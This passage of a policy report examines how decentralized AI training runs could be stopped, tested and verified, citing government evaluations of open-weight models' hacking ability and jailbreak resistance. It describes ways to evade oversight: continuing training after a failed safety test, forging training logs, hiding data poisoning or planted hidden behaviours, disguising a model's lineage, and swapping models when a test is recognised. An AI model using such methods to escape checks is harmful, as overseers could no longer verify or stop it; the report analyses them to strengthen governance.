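| Halt training | The company can do it at once | The developer can stop, but others can continue from published checkpoints | The coordinator usually can; without one, many contributors would have to leave |
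| Close a service | The company can switch it off | Every host has to stop separately | The service lasts while enough participants stay |
| Recall the weights | There is nothing to recall unless someone has stolen a copy | No one can recall copies that others have downloaded | No one can if contributors hold full copies; otherwise the model ends when every copy of one part is gone |

Recalling published weights is close to impossible, whoever trained the model. At 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Its license also lets anyone pass it on, so Covenant AI couldn't use copyright to get copies removed. A hosting company could take down the official page, which would stop some casual users, but copies can be hard to find. For example, greyAll's copy of the untrained Teutonic-II model is named "mimo-v2", so someone searching for "Teutonic"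 might overlook it.

Acting against the services that run a model would be more practical, because serving many users still takes large data centers. A government could forbid cloud companies from running a particular model, even if thousands of people had the file. Those people could still run it privately if they had the hardware.

Shared networks could also weaken this control. Long cites Petals, a volunteer network that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second. That is about as fast as a person reads, which would be enough for one user's conversation but far too slow for a business with thousands of customers. For now, such a network could keep a banned model available without making it widely useful.

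An unextractable model would be the clearest case of the no-off problem, because it would exist only inside the network. In one way, though, it would be easier to get rid of than an open-weight model, because nobody would have a complete copy. If everyone holding a particular part left the network or deleted that part, the model would stop working, and nobody could restore it without a backup of that part.

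### What could a court order reach?

No court appears to have ordered a decentralized training run to stop, but the order against Ooki DAO also applied to the companies that hosted its website and registered its domain name. A judge could similarly extend an order against a training run to the businesses it relies on.

The coordinator is the obvious first target for an order to stop a decentralized run. Pluralis could comply by shutting down its own machines or refusing to renew contributors' credentials. An order to Covenant AI would have had less effect, because Bittensor's co-founder replaced the company's system within four days of its departure. A court could then have ordered him to stop too, since his identity was public. It would have more trouble if the people who took over were anonymous, or if the replacement lived in a country that wouldn't enforce the order.

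Cutting off storage would be the quickest way to interrupt a run like Covenant-72B. Participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare accounts, and Lidin and colleagues explain that everyone in the run could see where each account was. An investigator who joined could therefore have listed the accounts. If a court ordered Cloudflare to close them, training would stop until the participants found another provider. The interruption might last only days, because every participant had the latest weights. Cloudflare's customer records could be more useful than the interruption, because they might show who the participants were.

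Removing the software from code-hosting sites would probably achieve the least. Contributors already have copies, and BlockEden.xyz reports that people restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from public code. A removal order might still make it harder for newcomers to find a version they could trust.

Restricting token exchanges may be the most effective way to stop a run that pays its contributors in tokens. A contributor who spends $1,200 a day on chips has to turn tokens into ordinary money, usually through an exchange, and exchanges with American or European customers generally have to obey the courts there. Contributors could trade elsewhere, but probably at worse prices. Restricting exchanges would not work against volunteers, or against people who own their hardware and are willing to hold the tokens for years.

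Any one of these orders alone would leave time to adapt, so a court or regulator would do better to use several at once. Rahman similarly advises officials to inspect a suspected network's sites at the same time, because modern training systems can survive the loss of a few.

A built-in off-switch would let an authority disable chips without finding the right company. Ansari describes designs in which a chip needs a license that expires unless an authority renews it. In one version, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. These switches could work on every new machine in a network, even one without a coordinator. But Ansari says they still need research, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034. The political obstacle may last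 longer, since few governments would want to depend on chips that another government could turn off.

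## Who can test a model that has no single developer?

Before a regulator tries to stop a model, it needs evidence that the model is dangerous. Anyone who has a model's weights can run tests on it, so testing depends less on a single developer than most other governance tasks. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ability to assess a system from access to it and from the ability to verify others' claims about it. An evaluation needs six things, and a project with many contributors may supply only some of them.

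| What an evaluation needs | If the weights are public | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Anyone with the hardware can run, examine and alter it | Access to private models, including versions with safeguards switched off |
| Knowledge of its training | Testers rely on what the project published | Data records, settings and failed experiments |
| Effort to draw out its full ability | Testers can fine-tune the model and build tools for it | Advice on the prompts and settings that work best |
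| Money | Testers pay for staff and computers | Computing time or a fee |
| Time before release | None, because the model is already out | Early access |
| Someone bound to act on the result | Nobody, unless the law names a provider | The power to fix, delay or withdraw the model |

Testers with public weights can manage the first four without a developer, although not always as well. They can't make up for the last two.

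### What decentralized projects have tested

Lidin and colleagues tested the finished Covenant-72B on seven capability benchmarks. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. They gave the chat version 13 tests, including mathematics problems and a test of how exactly a model follows instructions. They also published sample answers, such as a fairy tale about a clock, some sorting code and an explanation of why the sky is blue.

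Lidin and colleagues report how well the model follows instructions, but they report no tests of dangerous capabilities or of whether it refuses harmful requests, and none of the sample prompts asks for anything harmful. This omission probably did little harm for a model roughly as capable as those of 2023. It would matter much more if a larger training run used the same tests.

Similarly, Avraham and colleagues' model card for Pluralis-8B covers the design, training settings and final training loss, but lists no safety tests. During training, a public dashboard showed the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks.

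Lidin and colleagues also tested two earlier decentralized models, using only their published weights. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and a checkpoint of Consilience scored 24.2%. MMLU questions have four options, so the Consilience checkpoint did no better than guessing.

Even these simple tests required some knowledge of how the models worked. Text given to INTELLECT-1 should start with a particular marker, because its training texts did. Consilience didn't work with the software that Lidin and colleagues used for the other models. A tester who missed such details could mistake a bad setup for a weak model, which would be a serious error in a test for dangerous abilities.

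### Government tests of open-weight models

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), regularly test open-weight models. The models they tested recently came from Chinese companies that trained them centrally, but the same testing methods would work on a decentralized model with public weights.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared about three weeks after the Beijing company Z.ai released the model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could neither see the questions nor adjust the model during the tests. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and a prompt from Z.ai. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI could do all this without contacting the company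 only because Z.ai had published the information it needed.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. One possible reason is that models saw the public test's questions during training, but the two tests also measure somewhat different skills.

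Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how CAISI worded them. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai, the developer, had published no results on hacking ability or safeguards, so CAISI's tests gave the public information that Z.ai had not.

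CAISI warns that these results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and anyone with the weights can remove them. For the American models in the comparison, CAISI measured hacking ability on non-public versions with some safeguards switched off. Testing a private model that way requires the developer's cooperation.

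### What the tests cost and when they happen

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, only on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The models also attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

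At Z.ai's advertised prices, each run of the network exercise with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46, so AISI's ten runs would cost about $460. The short tasks could use at most 875 million tokens, which would cost about $400 at the same average price. Designing the tests and paying experts to run them probably costs far more than the computing, but once a test exists, almost any research group could afford to repeat it on an open-weight model.

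Private groups do run such comparisons. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across several subjects, while AISI put it five months behind on its short hacking tasks.

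A model is harder to test before its weights are published. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), which published a joint assessment on July 23, could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network exercise, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

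The assessment came out four days before the planned release of the weights. Neither institute is a regulator, so even an alarming result would not have obliged Moonshot to wait.

A later model in the same series, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much more capable. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model Anthropic released in June, using three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by the time AISI published this result, so the result can help defenders prepare but can't keep the model from attackers.

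AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking. No decentralized model has come close to that level of skill, so government testers have had little reason to examine one. This could change suddenly if a much larger decentralized training run succeeded, and the testers would need staff and computers at short notice.

### Testing while training continues

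Decentralized projects that share their weights allow testing much earlier. Anyone who joined the Covenant-72B run could test the latest weights. Outsiders can use the run's published checkpoints to study how an ability developed and to repeat one another's tests on the same weights. At companies such as Anthropic, only invited evaluators can do comparable work on unfinished models.

But a checkpoint from pre-training might fail a hacking test because it doesn't follow instructions, even if it has learned a lot about hacking. A careful tester would fine-tune the checkpoint first, as a malicious user might. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens. In each 20-minute training period, a contributor's machine processed

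30 steps × 192 texts × 2,048 tokens ≈ 11.8 million tokens.

At that speed, one machine would need about 17 days to repeat the fine-tuning. Cruz gives a rental price of $50 an hour for such a machine, so this would cost about $21,000. A shorter fine-tuning would be cheaper and might be enough for a first test.

Testers could also miss sudden changes. At the end of pre-training, Covenant AI switched from ordinary web text to a better selection of data that included instructions, code and mathematics. Over the last 14.2 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total, the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. This took 90 rounds, or about 32 hours at the run's usual pace. Scores on four of the other six benchmarks fell slightly, so a tester tracking only those four would have missed the improvement.

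### When nobody holds the whole model

When each contributor holds only part of a model and no one can extract the whole, a tester can't download it, which would be the easiest form of access. One contributor's part would be of little use.

The tester could instead send questions through the network. In Pluralis-8B, the trainer programs that passed text through the model received a measure of how badly it had predicted the text. That measure would be enough to score a multiple-choice test, because the tester could submit each possible answer and see which one the model predicted best. To test written answers, the last part of the model would also have to return its predictions. The trainer programs also had access to the intermediate results passed between the model's parts, so a tester in the same position would learn more than an ordinary user.

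This kind of access has several weaknesses. The participants who hold the first part of the model receive the questions, so they could leak a private test. They could also recognize a test and send the questions to a different model. In Pluralis-8B, the copies of each part differed slightly and kept changing, so the same question might get a different answer an hour later. Most importantly, the tester couldn't fine-tune the model without the network's help, so they might underestimate what it could do.

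Pluralis could have given a tester a complete copy of its model, but a project that had truly given up central control would not have this option.

### Tests that hardware can certify

A project can also run its own tests, but outsiders then need a reason to trust the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that has encrypted memory and is isolated from the rest of the machine. Even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change what runs there.

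In an audit, the developer would first load the weights and the auditor would load the questions and the testing program, without either having to show its material to the other. The hardware would then run the test and sign a certificate stating which model took which test and what it scored. The certificate would go into a public registry and identify the model by a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered even one weight. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on typical audit benchmarks.

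This could suit a decentralized project, because contributors who don't trust one another could all check the same certificate. It might also make an unextractable model easier to test. Each participant could send its part, encrypted, to a protected machine that assembles the model, tests it and erases it without anyone seeing the full weights. But participants might send a weaker version of their part than the one they normally run. If copies of a part differ, as they did in Pluralis-8B, there would be no single fingerprint to check the submitted part against.

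A certificate shows that a test took place, but not that it was the right test. Covenant AI could have certified its MMLU score without anyone learning whether the model helps with hacking. A certificate also can't show how hard the tester tried. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities looks reassuring, so a project has a reason to use poor prompts and skip fine-tuning. It could also run many versions of a test and publish only the most favorable certificate, unless the registry recorded every attempt.

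Certificates would also go out of date quickly. Covenant-72B changed about every 21 minutes during training, so a certificate for one checkpoint would not have covered the next. A fine-tuned copy would have a new fingerprint, so users could see that nobody had certified it, but they wouldn't know whether it was more dangerous than the original. Users would also have to trust the company that made the protected hardware.

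### How a testing gate could work

Even a trustworthy result changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. A shared run could build that in with a testing gate, a point at which training pauses until evaluators approve the model. In a run like Covenant-72B, the gate could work as follows:

1. Before training starts, the coordinator publishes the token counts at which the run will pause, the tests, the passing scores and the names of the evaluators.
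2. When the run reaches a gate, the validator stops accepting updates and records the fingerprint of the current checkpoint.
3. The evaluators download that checkpoint, fine-tune it and test it.
4. Each evaluator signs a pass or a fail for that fingerprint. The validator accepts new updates only if enough of them, say three of five, have signed a pass.
5. If the model fails, the run ends, or the coordinator proposes a change and the evaluators test the result.

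Token counts alone would be a poor basis for scheduling gates. With a gate every 250 billion tokens, the last one before the end of Covenant-72B's training would have come at 1 trillion, before the late jump in its MMLU score. The run should therefore also pause before any major change in the data, and evaluators should test the finished model after fine-tuning.

Pausing training would be expensive. A typical round of Covenant-72B used about 24 machines, which would cost nearly $29,000 a day at $50 an hour each. If training stopped at four gates for ten business days each, as long as METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1, the idle machines would cost about $1.6 million, compared with roughly $2.6 million to rent them for the whole run. Contributors could cancel their rentals during a pause, but some might not come back.

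Testing in two stages would reduce delays. At every gate, the evaluators would run a set of automatic tests that takes a few hours. They would ask for a longer pause only if the model had crossed a warning threshold set in advance, such as completing a certain number of hacking tasks. Most gates would then cause little delay for a model as weak as Covenant-72B. However, the short tests would have to be able to detect a dangerous ability, which might not show up in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

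### Who would choose and pay the evaluators?

If the coordinator chose the evaluators, it could pick ones likely to approve. Token holders would have a similar conflict of interest, because a failed test could make their tokens worthless. A public body such as AISI could choose instead, but a project that wants to be independent of governments might refuse, and contributors in other countries might not accept the choice. As a compromise, several outside organizations could approve a list of qualified evaluators, and the software could draw a few from it at random for each gate.

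Evaluators should receive the same fee whether the model passes or fails. Paying them in the project's own tokens would defeat this, since a fail would reduce the tokens' value. Contributors or the coordinator could instead set aside ordinary money before the run starts. On the estimate above, 5% of Covenant-72B's machine costs would be about $130,000, enough for several rounds of fine-tuning and testing but not for a large permanent staff. A public institute could also pay for its own work, as CAISI and AISI already do.

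### Could contributors ignore a failed test?

In a run like Covenant-72B, no technical barrier would stop a group that disagreed with the evaluators from starting its own validator and continuing the training, because every contributor has the full weights and the software is public. The original project could stop paying the group, but a rival could offer new rewards.

The group's cost would depend on when the test fails. The table estimates that cost for Covenant-72B, using the speed and rental price above. More machines would shorten the time without changing the cost much.

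| Tokens completed at the gate | Tokens left | Time to finish on one machine | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 850 billion | 2.7 years | $1.2 million |
| 550 billion | 550 billion | 1.8 years | $780,000 |
| 1 trillion | 100 billion | 4 months | $140,000 |
| 1.09 trillion | 14 billion | 17 days | $20,000 |

A gate is therefore most effective early in training, when the model is least likely to have dangerous abilities. Tests are most informative late in training, but by then one contributor could finish the model alone for $20,000. The contributor may not even need to finish it if the checkpoint is already dangerous.

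Splitting the model would make it much harder to ignore a rule that training must stop after a failed test. Pluralis could have enforced such a rule by shutting down its own machines, but it could also have continued training.

To prevent that, the evaluators could hold an essential part of the model, so that neither the coordinator nor the contributors could continue without them. In Pluralis-8B, the first part ran on eight machines and used about a tenth of the run's computing power, which a well-funded institute could afford. The evaluators would have to keep the only copies, including backups, so they could destroy the model by accident. The coordinator and contributors might also train a replacement for the missing part, which would probably cost less than starting again.

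## Can anyone prove how a model was trained, and on what?

Tests measure what a model can do now, but many legal questions depend on its history. A copyright holder wants to know which data the model was trained on. A regulator applying a compute threshold needs to know how much computation the training took, and a court dividing up liability needs to know who did the training. The EU's rule on modified models depends on which earlier model someone started from. A record that supports a claim about one of these four facts may not support claims about the others. For example, a company could publish an accurate list of its data and still understate its computation, or omit that it started from someone else's weights.

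### What companies disclose now

In Europe, the main public record is the summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form, which the Commission describes as a minimum. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a provider must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day it puts the model on the EU market. Providers can give less detail about some data, such as licensed data.

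The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* mostly gave them a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. Both numbers had roughly doubled, probably in part because the lab had looked at more models. The AI Office is investigating whether providers are complying.

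The lab and the Mozilla Foundation set out a method for grading summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The grade reflects how informative a summary is, not whether it is accurate. If a company left a collection of pirated books out of its summary, an outsider without access to the data would have little to check the summary against.

Decentralized projects often disclose more, because contributors need the data to train the model. Lidin and colleagues name the source of most of Covenant-72B's data, a collection of web text called DCLM. They also give the mixture for the final stretch of training, which was about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text. These disclosures describe the data Covenant AI handed out, but a contributor could have trained on something else.

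### Replaying the training log

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log of training that someone else can replay. They wanted the true owner of a stolen model to be able to prove ownership, since a thief would have the final weights but not the history behind them. The method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the settings, the data used since the last save, and a digital fingerprint of that data.
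2. The developer encrypts the log for the checker, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.
3. The checker tests whether the starting weights look random. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The checker picks the largest changes in the weights, repeats those stretches of training, and compares the results with the saved weights.

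Checking only the largest changes to the model saves computation. Jia and colleagues expected honest training to change the model in small steps and a forger to need suspiciously large ones.

The comparison in the last step has to allow for small differences, because repeating the training on a different chip rarely gives exactly the same weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that a forger could exploit this tolerance by inventing saved weights so close together that every discrepancy fell within the allowed range. This worked even against a checker who repeated every stretch of training. A forger could also carry out a few large steps honestly, for the checker to find, and invent the rest. Several of these researchers had designed the original method, and they concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version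 without a better theory of how training works. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues still listed a version that works at scale and resists attack as an open problem.

### Checking which data a model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that makes forgery harder. A fingerprint of the whole dataset determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single character of the data, the fingerprint changes and the order no longer matches. A forger therefore can't pick convenient starting weights or arrange the data to lead to a model that already exists.

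Their second tool relies on a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. For any text, the checker can calculate

memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text,

where loss is a number for how badly the model predicts. If the developer really used the data in the stated order, memorization of each portion should peak at the first checkpoint after it. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern.

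The checker needs to test only about 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that this would take 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any repeats of suspicious stretches. They tested the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It detected when a developer had joined two different runs together or claimed to have used data they had skipped.

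Secret additions are harder to catch because the checker can't test for a text nobody has mentioned. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one stretch of ordinary web text, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating that stretch exposed the difference. But they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection. The method therefore can't rule out that a developer used a particular copyrighted book, or a small amount of data meant to plant a hidden behavior.

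It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of how companies train models, because the model produces its own practice data during training, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. Another obstacle for companies is that the checker has to see their data, code and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

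### Why two honest computers disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split large sums into many parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Over billions of calculations, these rounding differences can leave two honest contributors with slightly different weights.

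One solution is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the startup Gensyn, does this so that any remaining difference reveals an error or a lie. Two or more contributors do the same job, and the client accepts their results if they match. Otherwise, a referee finds the first point where they disagree.

Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps. Both contributors send fingerprints of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The contributors rerun those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and a third round narrows it to one. The referee then compares fingerprints of the individual operations within that step, finds the first mismatch and recomputes only that operation. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth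 of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the referee can use a much weaker machine than the contributors do.

The client gets the right answer if at least one contributor is honest. If they are all dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer. In a permissionless run, one person could register under several names and check their own work.

Doing everything twice at least doubles the computation, and adding numbers in a fixed order slows each computer down. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 chip and 374% longer on the older T4. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested only light fine-tuning, which took 126% longer. The system supported only one chip per contributor, so it could not have checked Covenant-72B, whose contributors each used at least eight.

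### Checking generated text

The practice attempts that contributors generated for INTELLECT-2 are easier to check than updates to the weights. A dishonest contributor might use a smaller, cheaper model than the one it was assigned. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), from Prime Intellect, presents a method for detecting this substitution from the intermediate values a model computes as it runs.

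For every 32 tokens, the contributor records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the resulting values with the recorded ones. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. They reject a record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially in size. In their tests, honest contributors with different chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches, while secretly adding an instruction to the prompt caused at least 67. The method made no mistakes in these tests, which included models of up to 70 billion parameters. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a check took 81 milliseconds.

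However, a contributor could generate the text with a small model and then run it through the large one to produce a valid record. Slightly fine-tuned copies of the correct model are also hard to detect. A valid record is evidence only about how the text was generated, so someone else still has to make sure the coordinator used the text in training.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The methods for checking training all require someone to see the data or the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by using cryptography to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could prove that it had trained a model on a particular dataset while keeping both secret.

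Cost is the obstacle to proving how a model was trained. Arun and colleagues estimate that such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves. Covenant-72B's training is estimated at $2.6 million in machine rental, so proving it could cost $26 billion.

Proof is closer to practical for light fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time for each step of 2,048 tokens. A checker could verify the final proof in under a fifth of a second. But Covenant-72B's fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens, or about 7 million such steps. One machine would need almost four years to prove them at 17 seconds each, even if a 72-billion-parameter model took no longer per step.

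A newer system avoids the problem by proving only how well the finished model performs on a test, although Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it a proof of training in *zkLLMPoT*. The developer first commits to the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them, and the developer proves the score. This could help an auditor test a private model, but it provides no evidence of how the developer made the model, and Liang and colleagues caution against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. They leave models held jointly by several parties for future work.

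The table compares the methods. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of a model's main operations, so their figure is an estimate, not the measured time for a complete proof.

| Method | Reported by | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a training log | Jia and colleagues | About 25 million parameters | Repeating a sample of the training |
| Memorization tests | Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training computation, plus any repeated stretches |
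| Duplicate work with a referee | Arun and colleagues | 1 billion (8 billion for light fine-tuning) | At least twice the work, with each copy 67% to 374% slower |
| Checking generated text | Ong and colleagues | 70 billion | 81 milliseconds per check for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training step | Liang and colleagues, citing earlier work | 10 million | About 15 minutes per step |
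| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | About 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

Apart from the check on generated text, every method in the table had its tests on models far smaller than Covenant-72B.

### How Covenant-72B checked its contributors

Covenant AI used a less compute-intensive check called Gauntlet, which scores how useful an update is without repeating the work behind it. The validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies a contributor's update, and measures the loss again. It does this once with text assigned to that contributor and once with other text.

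Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.010 on the contributor's assigned text and by 0.006 on other text. The larger improvement on the assigned text suggests that the contributor trained on it, for the same reason that Choi and colleagues' memorization test works. If the update helped more on the other text, the contributor would get a negative score. Someone who copied another contributor's update would have no particular advantage on their own assigned text, so they would probably fail about half the time.

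A single score is an unreliable measure of a contributor's update. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced Gauntlet with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, found that scores varied greatly between rounds, although the ranking of contributors was more consistent. The validator compared only five contributors per round and built up a rating for each over time, like a chess rating. In an earlier version, contributors and validators could have slightly different copies of the model, so it was hard to tell whether a bad score came from the update or from the mismatch.

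A good score is evidence that an update improved the model on the sampled text and that the contributor used at least some of its assigned data. It doesn't show that the contributor used all of that data, or that it used no other data. A contributor could add its own texts, possibly to poison the model, and its update could still improve the model most on the assigned data. The score also doesn't show how much computation the contributor did. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its authors could not measure exactly how much data each participant had processed.

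Replacing Gauntlet with a full replay of each update would be hard. Covenant-72B's contributors sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update and carried some of the remainder over to later rounds. To repeat a contributor's work, someone would need what that contributor had carried over from earlier rounds, as well as the shared weights and the assigned data.

Gauntlet also can't establish who did the work. A digital signature can tie an update to a Bittensor account, but the account's owner can transfer it or pay someone else to do the training.

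### How large a deposit would deter cheating?

If checking every update takes too many resources, a project can check a random sample and punish the cheaters it finds. Long suggests that contributors put down a deposit, which they lose if a check shows their work was wrong.

Suppose cheating saves a contributor an amount g, and the project catches it with probability p. A cheater who gets away with it gains g, and one who is caught gains nothing and loses the deposit, S. Cheating loses money on average if

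p × S > (1 − p) × g, so S > g × (1 − p) / p.

Renting a machine for one of Covenant-72B's 20-minute training periods would cost about $17, so suppose cutting corners saves $10. If the project catches 5% of cheating, then

S > $10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $190.

The same deposit deters someone who cheats in every round. On average, they would cheat successfully 19 times, gaining $190, before being caught and losing the deposit. If they could keep the $10 from the round in which they were caught, the deposit would have to exceed $200.

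Here p is the chance of catching the cheating, which is lower than the chance of checking an update if checks can miss cheating. If the project checks 5% of updates and each check catches cheating only half the time, p is 2.5% and the deposit must exceed $390. If the cheater also controls the validator, p could be zero, and no deposit would be large enough.

Checks could also wrongly penalize honest contributors. Suppose rounding causes a check to fail one honest update in 1,000. A contributor who submits an update every 21 minutes for 100 days would face about 340 checks and have a 29% chance of losing a deposit. The project could avoid this by accepting larger differences, but Fang and colleagues showed how a forger can exploit a generous tolerance.

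A $190 deposit is small compared with the price of eight B200 chips, so it would exclude few contributors from a run like Covenant-72B. But it deters only people who cheat to save money. If ruining the model or planting a hidden behavior is worth $1 million to a competitor or a government, the same formula gives a $19 million deposit, which hardly any honest contributor could afford.

### Which earlier model did this one come from?

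Digital fingerprints identify only exact copies, so they can't show that one model is a modified version of another. Comparing the models' weights is more useful. Fang and colleagues repeatedly trained a small image classifier on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The straight-line distance between the finished models' weights averaged about 71 units, compared with about 55 units between a typical model's weights and all zeros. Independent training therefore seems very unlikely to produce nearly identical weights, even with the same data, so two models that have them almost certainly share an ancestor.

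Comparing two models' weights doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The comparison works best after light fine-tuning, because long further training moves the weights away from where they started. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its internal units so that the weights look different but the model behaves the same. Training a new model on an old one's answers could pass on many of the old model's abilities without making the weights similar. Outsiders can't make the comparison if a company keeps its weights private.

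If the developer cooperates, a record of the starting point would be better evidence. Jia and colleagues propose a "chain of trust", in which each model's proof refers to an earlier proof for the weights it started from. Without that link, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

A long chain of proofs can fail even when every proof is honest. The first Teutonic model would need a proof for each of its 203 winning challengers. Even if an honest proof passed 99% of the time, all 203 would pass only about 13% of the time, so a checker would have to recheck the failures before concluding that anyone had lied.

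To apply the EU's one-third rule for modified models, a regulator has to know which model a person started from and how much training they added. The regulator may be able to identify the starting model by its similar weights, but needs a reliable record of computation to measure the added training.

### A permanent log can still be false

Publishing a record on a blockchain makes it very hard to change afterward. This can settle which of two people published a model first, but it doesn't show that the record was true when someone wrote it.

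*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to forge a training log by replacing some of the data with other data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A company accused of training on private medical records could produce a log that lists only harmless data, and a checker who replayed it would get nearly the right weights. Storing the log on a blockchain would not expose the forgery, because a blockchain only preserves what is recorded on it.

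A project could publish a fingerprint of its data before the run and one of the weights after every round. Requiring these entries would make lying harder, because a developer would have to plan the deception before knowing how training would turn out. Choi and colleagues argue that their fixed data order blocks this kind of forgery.

Fingerprints are useful only while the files they identify exist. If Covenant-72B's contributors delete the updates from their Cloudflare accounts and nobody else has copies, an investigator can no longer examine what each contributed, even if a permanent fingerprint of every update remains.

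## Can a hostile contributor change what the model learns?

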